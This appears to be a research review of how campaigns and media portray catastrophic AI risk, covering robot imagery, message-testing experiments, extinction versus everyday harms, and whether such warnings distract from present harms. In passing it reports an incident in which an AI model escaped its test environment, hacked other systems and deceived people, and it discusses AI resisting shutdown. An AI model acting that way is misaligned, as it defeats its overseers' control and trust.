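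Better Images of AI, a nonprofit in London, commissions artists to make free alternatives to robot pictures for anyone to use. It argues that robot pictures give people unrealistic expectations of AI and hide the humans responsible for building it, according to *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025). Critics also worry that such pictures feed fears of an apocalypse. A campaign that thinks an apocalypse is possible wouldn't mind the fear, but hiding the builders would be a problem, because such a campaign usually wants people to put pressure on them.

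Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the complaint about numbers was true in Germany. They collected 818 pictures from 589 articles about AI, published in six national newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coders listed the objects in each picture. People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in the later period, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16% to 7% of the objects, and computers became more common than robots. Only 8% of the later articles about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had a picture of a robot.

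The number of robots rose even though their share fell. The coders found 67 in the later period, compared with about 35 in 2019 (16 per cent of 219 objects), because the newspapers were by then publishing more than four times as many pictures. Someone who read all six publications would have seen nearly twice as many robots as before, almost all of them humanoid.

The German count and the Royal Society's description could both be right. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues looked at articles about AI in general, while the Royal Society was describing British articles about AI safety, for which an editor has more reason to want a frightening picture. The German coders also did not record how an object was drawn, so they counted a friendly robot the same as a menacing one.

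Other researchers have reached different totals. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to sort pictures from the website AITopics and named sensationalism as one of three main visual frames. Robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, who report this result, say it is hard to assess because Zhai and colleagues don't name all the news outlets or fully explain the automated coding. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2019 conference presentation by Kong, who found people in 72% of the AI pictures in the New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. Pictures of AI applications in both newspapers typically showed a humanoid robot. Kong's findings suggest that both sides could be right, because editors mostly illustrate articles about AI with people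 but have often chosen a robot when they wanted a picture of the AI itself.

People who work on AI may also think the coverage is bleaker than it is. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* describes interviews with researchers who believed that the public sees AI presented as either a marvel or an imminent danger. The news articles that the interviewers checked were overwhelmingly optimistic. Researchers in digital health coined the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the untested belief that negative coverage, and Terminator pictures in particular, are to blame for public concern about AI. Their automated analysis of news from 1956 to 2018 did not support the claim that coverage was negative. But they analysed only the sentiment of the text, so a positive article with a menacing picture would still have counted as positive.

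A news outlet can also present AI as catastrophic without showing a robot. In June 2023 the cover of TIME magazine read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. A study that counted only pictures of robots would miss this cover. It didn't indicate how likely this outcome was, so a passer-by could have taken a possibility for a forecast. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critical essay, treats the cover as part of a wave of "mass hysteria" and quotes another headline from the period, "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" That headline included "could", but it also added evil and robots, and the fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on either.

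### Skynet, Siri and 1,936 Americans

Pictures of menacing robots might not influence what people think about AI, however common they are. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested their effect in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults. All participants read a short definition of AI, which mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". The researchers then varied the text and the pictures independently and at random.

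One group read no further text. A second read that, according to some people, AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third read that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". The fourth group read both sentences. Participants also saw either no picture, an Amazon Echo speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, two real personal robots, or film villains. The villain pictures showed a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films) and Ultron, a robot from an Avengers film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

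| Text | Average support for AI, across all picture groups |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| No extra sentence | 2.50 |
| Frightening sentence | 2.41 |

The people who read the hopeful sentence and those who read the frightening one differed significantly, but only by 0.17 standard deviations, and neither group differed significantly from the people who read no extra sentence. The pictures had no significant effect on their own and explained about 0.2% of the variation in support. The effect of a picture did depend significantly on the text beside it, but this interaction explained only about 1% of the variation.

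On a five-point scale, support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening sentence and saw the film villains. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the Echo and Siri. The gap between them isn't a fair measure of the pictures' effect, because these two groups also read opposite sentences and are the extremes of 16 groups. A fairer comparison is with everyone who read the frightening sentence. Their average was 2.41, which is 0.19 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, above the 2.22.

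Bingaman and colleagues suggest that many participants didn't know enough about AI to tell what a picture was meant to imply unless the text with it implied the same thing. This seems plausible, since a Terminator beside a dictionary definition could be a warning or just decoration, but beside "the end of humanity" it is clearly a warning. The studies of climate change pictures they review had mixed results on whether words and pictures reinforce each other, so this finding needs repeating.

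The experiment also leaves out much of what a campaigner would want to know. The researchers measured support for AI, not belief that it could cause a catastrophe. Someone could favour funding AI research and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. The main reason for putting a robot on a poster is to make people look, but the researchers paid participants $3 to finish the survey, so the experiment can't show whether robots attract attention. Participants also saw the pictures only once and answered straight away. Ten years of robots in the news might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing them.

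An earlier, smaller experiment hinted that film robots can influence how people picture AI without changing their opinions much. In *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, students read articles that presented AI as progress, as a danger, or as both. The article that presented it as both produced stronger positive emotions, but the researcher found no other clear effects of the framing. Still, the students' open-ended answers suggested that killer robots from films were part of how they understood AI.

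### "Killer robots" at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have faced the same question for longer. Opponents of their coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, accuse it of frightening the public with science fiction. When experts met at the United Nations to discuss such weapons, the Wall Street Journal illustrated its report with a still from *Robocop* and Reuters used *The Terminator*, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet factor*. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers rather than the campaign organisations. News outlets may likewise use pictures of robots in stories about an AI campaign that avoids them on its own website.

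Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested the effect of science fiction on 1,000 Americans and published the results in *International Studies Quarterly*. They first tested the label, and reported on the politics website Good Authority that people were no more opposed to autonomous weapons when the question called them "killer robots". An earlier survey by Carpenter had found the same. It also found that using the coalition's name in the question did not change support for a ban campaign.

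Carpenter and Young then tested whether reminding people of science fiction changed their views on autonomous weapons. They asked all participants which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so they had science fiction freshly in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest fans.

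The result for fans is harder to interpret than the overall result because people choose which films to watch, and someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films in which machines are the enemy. The question order was random, so the extra opposition after a reminder is better evidence that fiction affects opinion, but it comes from a small part of the sample. Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans who oppose these weapons mostly have reasonable fears about the weapons themselves. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

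These findings have limited relevance to warnings about superintelligence. Carpenter and Young used a label and a list of titles, and the list is probably less vivid than a picture of a metal skull. "Killer robot" is also a fairly accurate description of an autonomous weapon, so the label may have had no effect because people learned nothing new from it. A superintelligence might have no body, in which case a robot on a poster would give people an idea they didn't already have.

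### People who find the films realistic

Researchers can also look for the influence of films by asking whether people who believe them have different expectations of real AI. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Asked to describe AI in one word, 37% gave a word such as "robot" or "android". When they could pick several images that came to mind, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. In the same survey, 35% called the Terminator films' portrayal of AI realistic and 49% called it unrealistic.

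People who thought that entertainment media in general portray AI realistically were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) thought AI could take over, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who found them unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.3 and describe the relationship as statistically significant, but a simple test on those four counts alone would not rule out chance.

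The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic. Among those with a definite view of AI's future, 83% of them were optimistic, compared with 64% of people who found the portrayals unrealistic. This doesn't fit the idea that believing in films makes people afraid of AI. But Nader and colleagues asked about entertainment as a whole, which includes the lovable robot in *Wall-E* as well as the Terminator, so people who called it realistic could have had either in mind.

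Nader and colleagues found no significant relationship between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world. Because they ran a survey rather than an experiment, they can't tell whether films shape people's expectations or people judge films by their existing expectations. Someone who already thinks an AI takeover is possible will find a film about one more realistic.

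### What has changed since 2020

All three studies precede ChatGPT. In spring 2020, an American asked to name a real AI system might have thought of a smart speaker. Today she may talk to a chatbot every day, which could make a Terminator seem sillier, but she may also have read about the attack on Hugging Face, which could have the opposite effect. The old experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and no one appears to have repeated the picture experiment with today's public.

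The closest recent experiments varied words rather than pictures. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave American participants several pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 responses remained, 97 of them from the group that read about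 danger.

The human-sounding wording had little or no immediate effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, or on their other views. The articles about danger changed people's views substantially, and also led them to describe a chatbot in more human terms when the researchers asked them to write about a conversation with one. So a warning in plain prose may encourage people to imagine something like a person, even without a picture of a robot.

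This fits the 2020 result fairly well, since in both experiments an explicit statement about danger or benefit mattered more than what accompanied it. But Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, while people look at a poster for only a few seconds. People who have just read several warnings may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

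*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 1,151 people read a positively or negatively framed news article about working with robots. The articles focused on jobs, autonomy or safety. Participants then rated how safe, beneficial and valuable such work seemed, and the framing influenced how they weighed the risks against the benefits. This finding is useful to a factory introducing robot arms, but a worker's fear of injury is very different from a fear of extinction.

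### Is *The Terminator* a fair shorthand?

With so little experimental evidence, much of the dispute is about whether the comparison with *The Terminator* is accurate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk post, the pseudonymous writer skluug argues that campaigners should accept it. According to skluug, the case for worrying about AI is that humans may create AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. *The Terminator* has the same premise, which skluug thinks is why the story is plausible enough to film. In skluug's view, a campaigner who says "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone will only confuse people.

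skluug also suspects that campaigners reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and considers this dishonest. In skluug's view, people find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and a campaigner who expects something similar can't avoid that reaction by changing the subject. Fiction has helped before. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for tracking asteroids.

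People who object to comparing AI risk to The Terminator usually say that the film is about malice. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and the podcaster Sam Harris called armies of malicious robots a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky told Harris that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. But skluug cites the script, in which Skynet decides to exterminate humans because it "saw all people as a threat". In the second film, it fights back when people try to switch it off. Nobody in either film says that it hates anyone. Many AI safety researchers worry that an AI would resist being shut down, because a system with almost any goal would have a reason to do so.

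skluug is right about the script, but the script isn't in the picture. A person who sees a metal skull with red eyes has to remember a line of dialogue from 1984 to know that Skynet was protecting itself. Without that line, the skull looks malicious. In conversation this hardly matters, because a speaker can say "like *The Terminator*, but without the time travel or the hatred". A designer with one picture and six words can't add the corrections.

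The picture also suggests a war that humans can win. skluug concedes that the films show a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything very clever, probably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. skluug replies that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator". That reply works well in an essay, but a Terminator poster could both sensationalise and trivialise the risk. The metal soldiers are more lurid than the campaigners' evidence supports, and the fair fight makes the danger look more manageable than they believe it is. Someone who takes the fight seriously might sensibly conclude that the army should prepare for it, whereas MIRI wants nobody to build the machines in the first place.

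A brief reference to *The Terminator* may still be useful. The Royal Society suggests that researchers can use well-known stories as a hook and then explain how the real technology differs. A ten-minute video could do this by opening with Skynet. A billboard has no room for the explanation, so its designer would have to rely on people looking it up later.

### Drawing a system that does not exist

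A designer who leaves out the Terminator still has to choose what to show instead. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues advise journalists to match the picture to the technology, for instance by not illustrating language models with robots. This is sound advice for an article about ChatGPT, because anyone can check that ChatGPT is a program on a screen. Superintelligence does not exist, so no one can check a picture of it in the same way. It might control robots, so a picture of one wouldn't necessarily be wrong, but it would commit the campaign to a detail that its argument doesn't need.

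The Royal Society points out that visual storytelling needs bodies, which is one reason films give AI a human form. Software has no body, and a photograph of the data centre where it runs is accurate but shows a building that looks like a warehouse. Even the attack on Hugging Face would have looked like text on a screen.

Designers can instead picture the people involved. MIRI's close-up of a girl's eye shows somebody who might die. A photograph of AI company executives would show who makes the decisions, and would address Better Images of AI's complaint that robots hide the humans responsible. It could also look like a personal attack. TIME used lettering alone, which avoids inventing a likeness but relies entirely on the words.

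Even a sober poster with no robots on it may remind people of robots from films. An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the words "artificial intelligence" "summon up the kind of Terminator" that people know from films. Almost all the experts in that study considered superintelligence more suited to fiction than to reality.

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole visual identity of a campaign about catastrophic AI risk. Researchers have changed a sentence, a label or a set of pictures, but a real campaign combines pictures with colours, a typeface, a logo and a slogan. If a picture's effect depends on the sentence beside it, as Bingaman and colleagues found, researchers can't work out the effect of a whole design by adding up the effects of its parts. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly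 assign people new to the subject to see the same sentence about extinction either in MIRI's design or beside a Terminator. They could then ask everyone what the poster was about and whether they thought it was advertising a film.

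## Which messages raise concern, and does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Researchers who test written warnings about AI have mostly found that extinction moves people less than more familiar harms do. In an American survey the strongest messages were about jobs and children, and in a British trial they were about the environment. Reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about AI's other harms, although nobody has shown the same for legislators. Nearly all of this evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In focus groups soon afterwards, hearing about the attack made an AI catastrophe seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed it as fearmongering.

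### Eighteen messages, six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings most likely to make Americans act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so each person judged each message about three times. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

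Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children scored almost equally well, so a campaigner could probably use any of them. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, people picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Each theme's score depends on only three sentences, so one clumsy sentence can lower it a lot, and different messages about extinction might have scored better.

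According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The detailed results are slightly more favorable. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The survey also can't show that extinction messages fail to persuade anyone, because someone who finds all four messages on the screen alarming still has to call one the least compelling. The researchers didn't include a group that saw no messages, so they can't tell whether even the best ones made people more likely to act. They conclude that messages about jobs have the most potential to mobilise people, but their own focus groups give some reason to doubt this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

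The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they say openly that they want the public to demand regulation. They had a favourite theory before the test. In June 2025 they had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They describe the message test as validating that approach. This doesn't discredit the result, but they wrote the messages themselves, so it would be reassuring to repeat the test with extinction messages written by a group that expects them to work, such as MIRI.

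### A British trial

A British study reached a similar conclusion about extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thinks that fears of extinction are mistaken, described it in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. According to Ng, the study found that the extinction message had largely failed and that AI-enabled warfare and environmental concerns resonated better. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists a post about the same study by Weiss-Blatt, the critic of *The AI Doc*, and gives its title as *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*

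The study is almost certainly the one that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, published in March 2026. It was a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to set the strongest theme at 100, so the extinction score doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign.

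Extinction ranked last in both countries, but jobs ranked first in the United States and only in the middle in Britain. Americans may worry more about losing their jobs. The studies also asked different things, as one had people choose the most compelling of four sentences and the other had them read about one harm and decide whether to do anything. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme, so nobody knows whether it would have ranked above jobs in their survey.

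The news may have influenced both rankings. While Social Change Lab was collecting answers, there was a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. In the week the scandal peaked, participants' written comments contained more anger about child safety. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise suspect that current security worries raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction.

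Social Change Lab ran its trial partly to help campaigners. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab promised evidence that campaigners and their funders could use immediately, but warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it. Ng objects to searching for whichever fear will turn people against AI, but his objection is to the motives rather than the figures.

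### Why might extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations may be correct, but the survey did not test them.

People do seem to care about extinction in general. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing human extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

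People may care about extinction without thinking of AI as a likely cause. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. Most commuters who see a poster about extinction from AI would therefore have to add AI to the dangers they already have in mind. When researchers asked people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement why they disagreed, the most common theme was that other priorities were more important. Only 2.9% of the responses dismissed fears about AI as science fiction.

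Another possibility is that the messages were too short. Wilson, who argues for more public outreach about AI risk, cites a poll in which 67% of people thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, while 72% of adults worried little or not at all about the risks. Wilson concludes that people don't understand what greater intelligence would imply. A single sentence about extinction doesn't explain why a clever machine would be dangerous, whereas people need no explanation of why losing their job would be bad. But brevity can't fully explain the result, because participants in the British trial had time to read about extinction and it still came last.

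Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced both public opinion and policy, although nuclear war might also threaten everyone. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities, whereas AI catastrophe has no such precedent. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a rough guide, since a person can want AI regulated without looking it up. If they are right about *The Day After*, people can respond to a threat to everyone as long as something real helps them imagine it. Campaigners could then make extinction messages more persuasive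 with a vivid story or a real incident.

### One victim or many

Psychologists call one version of this idea the identifiable victim effect, in which people respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to many. Tabi Ward tested it with stories about AI in an experiment for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

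The researchers measured concern about AI risks before and after participants read the stories. Every story raised concern, but the stories about individual victims raised it significantly more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness appeared to explain the difference in concern. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the type of story people read, but not how vivid it was. Another quality of vivid stories, such as the sympathy they create for the victim, could have caused the difference.

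None of the stories was about extinction. The closest was the one about chemical weapons, in which a nerve agent designed by AI had poisoned the victim. It was the most compelling, even though it was hypothetical and set in the future while the others were based on news reports. Campaigners can therefore make a danger vivid before it has harmed anyone, as MIRI tries to do with the girl in "Do Not Accept".

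But a vivid story doesn't show how likely the danger is. Readers would probably worry just as much about the poisoned victim whether the chance of such an attack were one in a million or one in ten. A campaign that used the story without indicating the odds could easily sensationalise the risk, and a test that measured only concern would count that campaign as a success.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends concrete examples, but only from real life. It advises people who want the public to see AI as a matter of social justice, so its examples concern harm to communities, especially marginalised ones. It also suggests stressing that humans design and operate AI, because this helps people see that they can influence it. A campaign about extinction can now use the Hugging Face incident as a real example.

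### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them. The research company Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. It recruited conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises both rounds.

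Engagious expected people to take catastrophic risks more seriously if the script began with problems that already bothered them. The script moved from present-day worries to catastrophic risks and then to regulation. It proposed six measures: government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

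In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

Before the August round, Engagious removed the three men and put in a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. The script now had four steps:

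1. AI is already causing problems with jobs, data centres, children, privacy and dehumanisation.
2. New problems are emerging, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people.
3. In future, humans could use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI could become a threat to humans by itself.
4. AI companies are not taking safety seriously enough, so the government should adopt the six measures.

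Most participants had not heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed its part in it three weeks before the August round began. Many were horrified by it. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that the future problems no longer seemed implausible. This is consistent with what Trippenbach and colleagues claim about *The Day After*.

The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence that the incident made the difference, because Engagious changed several things at once. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged in the script that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star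 Trek*, but still found the danger plausible. Replacing the company heads with the incident also combined two changes, and conservatives who distrust Altman might have liked the script better if Engagious had only cut his name.

Engagious could have separated these effects by assigning people at random to hear the company heads, the incident, both or neither. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. Focus groups of any size can't be used to estimate what share of Americans would react the same way. They are more useful for finding arguments to test on a larger scale.

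Engagious' outline, like MIRI's card on the incident, leaves out that the agents were trying to pass a test. If the script left this out too, participants may have been more horrified than the facts warranted.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, plentiful food and a booming economy, and they did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This shows that this script was weak, but an AI company with a good advertising agency might write a more convincing one.

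The result about regulation may be the most useful one for campaigns. A campaign for compulsory incident reports apparently doesn't have to persuade people that AI could kill everyone. But the six measures didn't include a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI and MIRI want, and people who agreed to incident reports might well reject a ban.

### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

The Distraction Argument holds that even a persuasive extinction warning may draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the argument is right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

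In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in subject matter.

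Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would be evidence that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

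| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
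| Impact if they happened (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would otherwise have appeared significant by chance. Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of them is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly misses significance. A critic could fairly point to it, but it did not reappear in June with more participants. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales.

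In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took human extinction literally. A ten-point scale may leave too little room above "very significant", or some people may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something less than human extinction.

The experiments measured people's responses immediately after they read five headlines. They can't rule out that years of such headlines would reduce interest in other harms, or that newspapers would print fewer stories about bias. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

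### Do they distract legislators?

Participants in the experiments could rate both kinds of danger highly, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other harms, but says the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and what regulators pay attention to. Funding, expertise and civil servants' time are also limited, so work on superintelligence leaves less of each for harms such as deepfakes.

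*Big bang, low bar* reports that people were discussing extinction risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The members also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

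To show that a summit about extinction distracted ministers, critics would need evidence that the time they spent on it came out of work on present harms. The summit might instead have persuaded them to spend more time on AI issues of every kind. Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument by asking whether talk of existential risk caused a supposed effect, and whether that effect draws attention from current harms. For example, some critics say such talk encourages hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the critics were right about the cause, more investment in AI would not necessarily lead anyone to neglect its present harms.

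Swoboda and colleagues concede that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. A designer can avoid these features fairly easily. Team Human, for instance, puts scams and deepfakes on the same page as extinction.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Cars cause both air pollution and warming, so a policy that takes them off the road helps with both. AI campaigners can't always find a policy that addresses both immediate and distant harms. A law against sexual deepfakes, for example, would protect people now but do almost nothing to delay superintelligence. Independent testing and incident reports are more promising, because regulators could use them to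 find present faults as well as signs of more serious dangers.

### An unpersuasive message can still be true

Message tests measure how people react to a claim, not whether it is true, so they cannot settle the dispute over whether AI could cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Ng that extinction messages have failed, but they consider the risk real and say that logical analysis and leading experts support that view. Ng deeply disagrees with people who expect extinction and is glad their argument has lost ground.

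A low score also doesn't settle whether a campaign should mention extinction. A group that mainly wants safety tests could reasonably talk about jobs and children and leave extinction out. A group that wants nobody to build superintelligence has a harder choice, because a public worried about jobs might be satisfied with retraining schemes. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks, but they did not test whether they do. Honesty is also an issue, as MIRI argued in 2024, because supporters may feel deceived if they learn that campaigners who talk about employment privately expect everyone to die.

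The older results may also be out of date. Ward, Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Social Change Lab all gathered their data before the Hugging Face incident. *Pull the plug*, a news report on the regional Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, gives figures for volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a protest group with members in 17 countries. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the incident and reached 681 in the week when Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

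So an extinction warning can move some people to act, at least when it comes from an insider and the news is already full of stories about rogue AI agents. This is consistent with the surveys, because 681 people are a tiny and unusual part of the public, and a message that most people rank last can still recruit them. An organisation that needs a few hundred committed volunteers has less reason to worry about how the message ranks nationally than one that needs a majority of voters.

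## Does frightening people lead them to act?

Frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and they work better when people also learn of a way to reduce the danger. But most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, where people can protect themselves by, for example, quitting smoking or getting vaccinated before they travel. People who read that AI could kill everyone can't protect themselves like that, so the findings apply only partly to warnings about AI.

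### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

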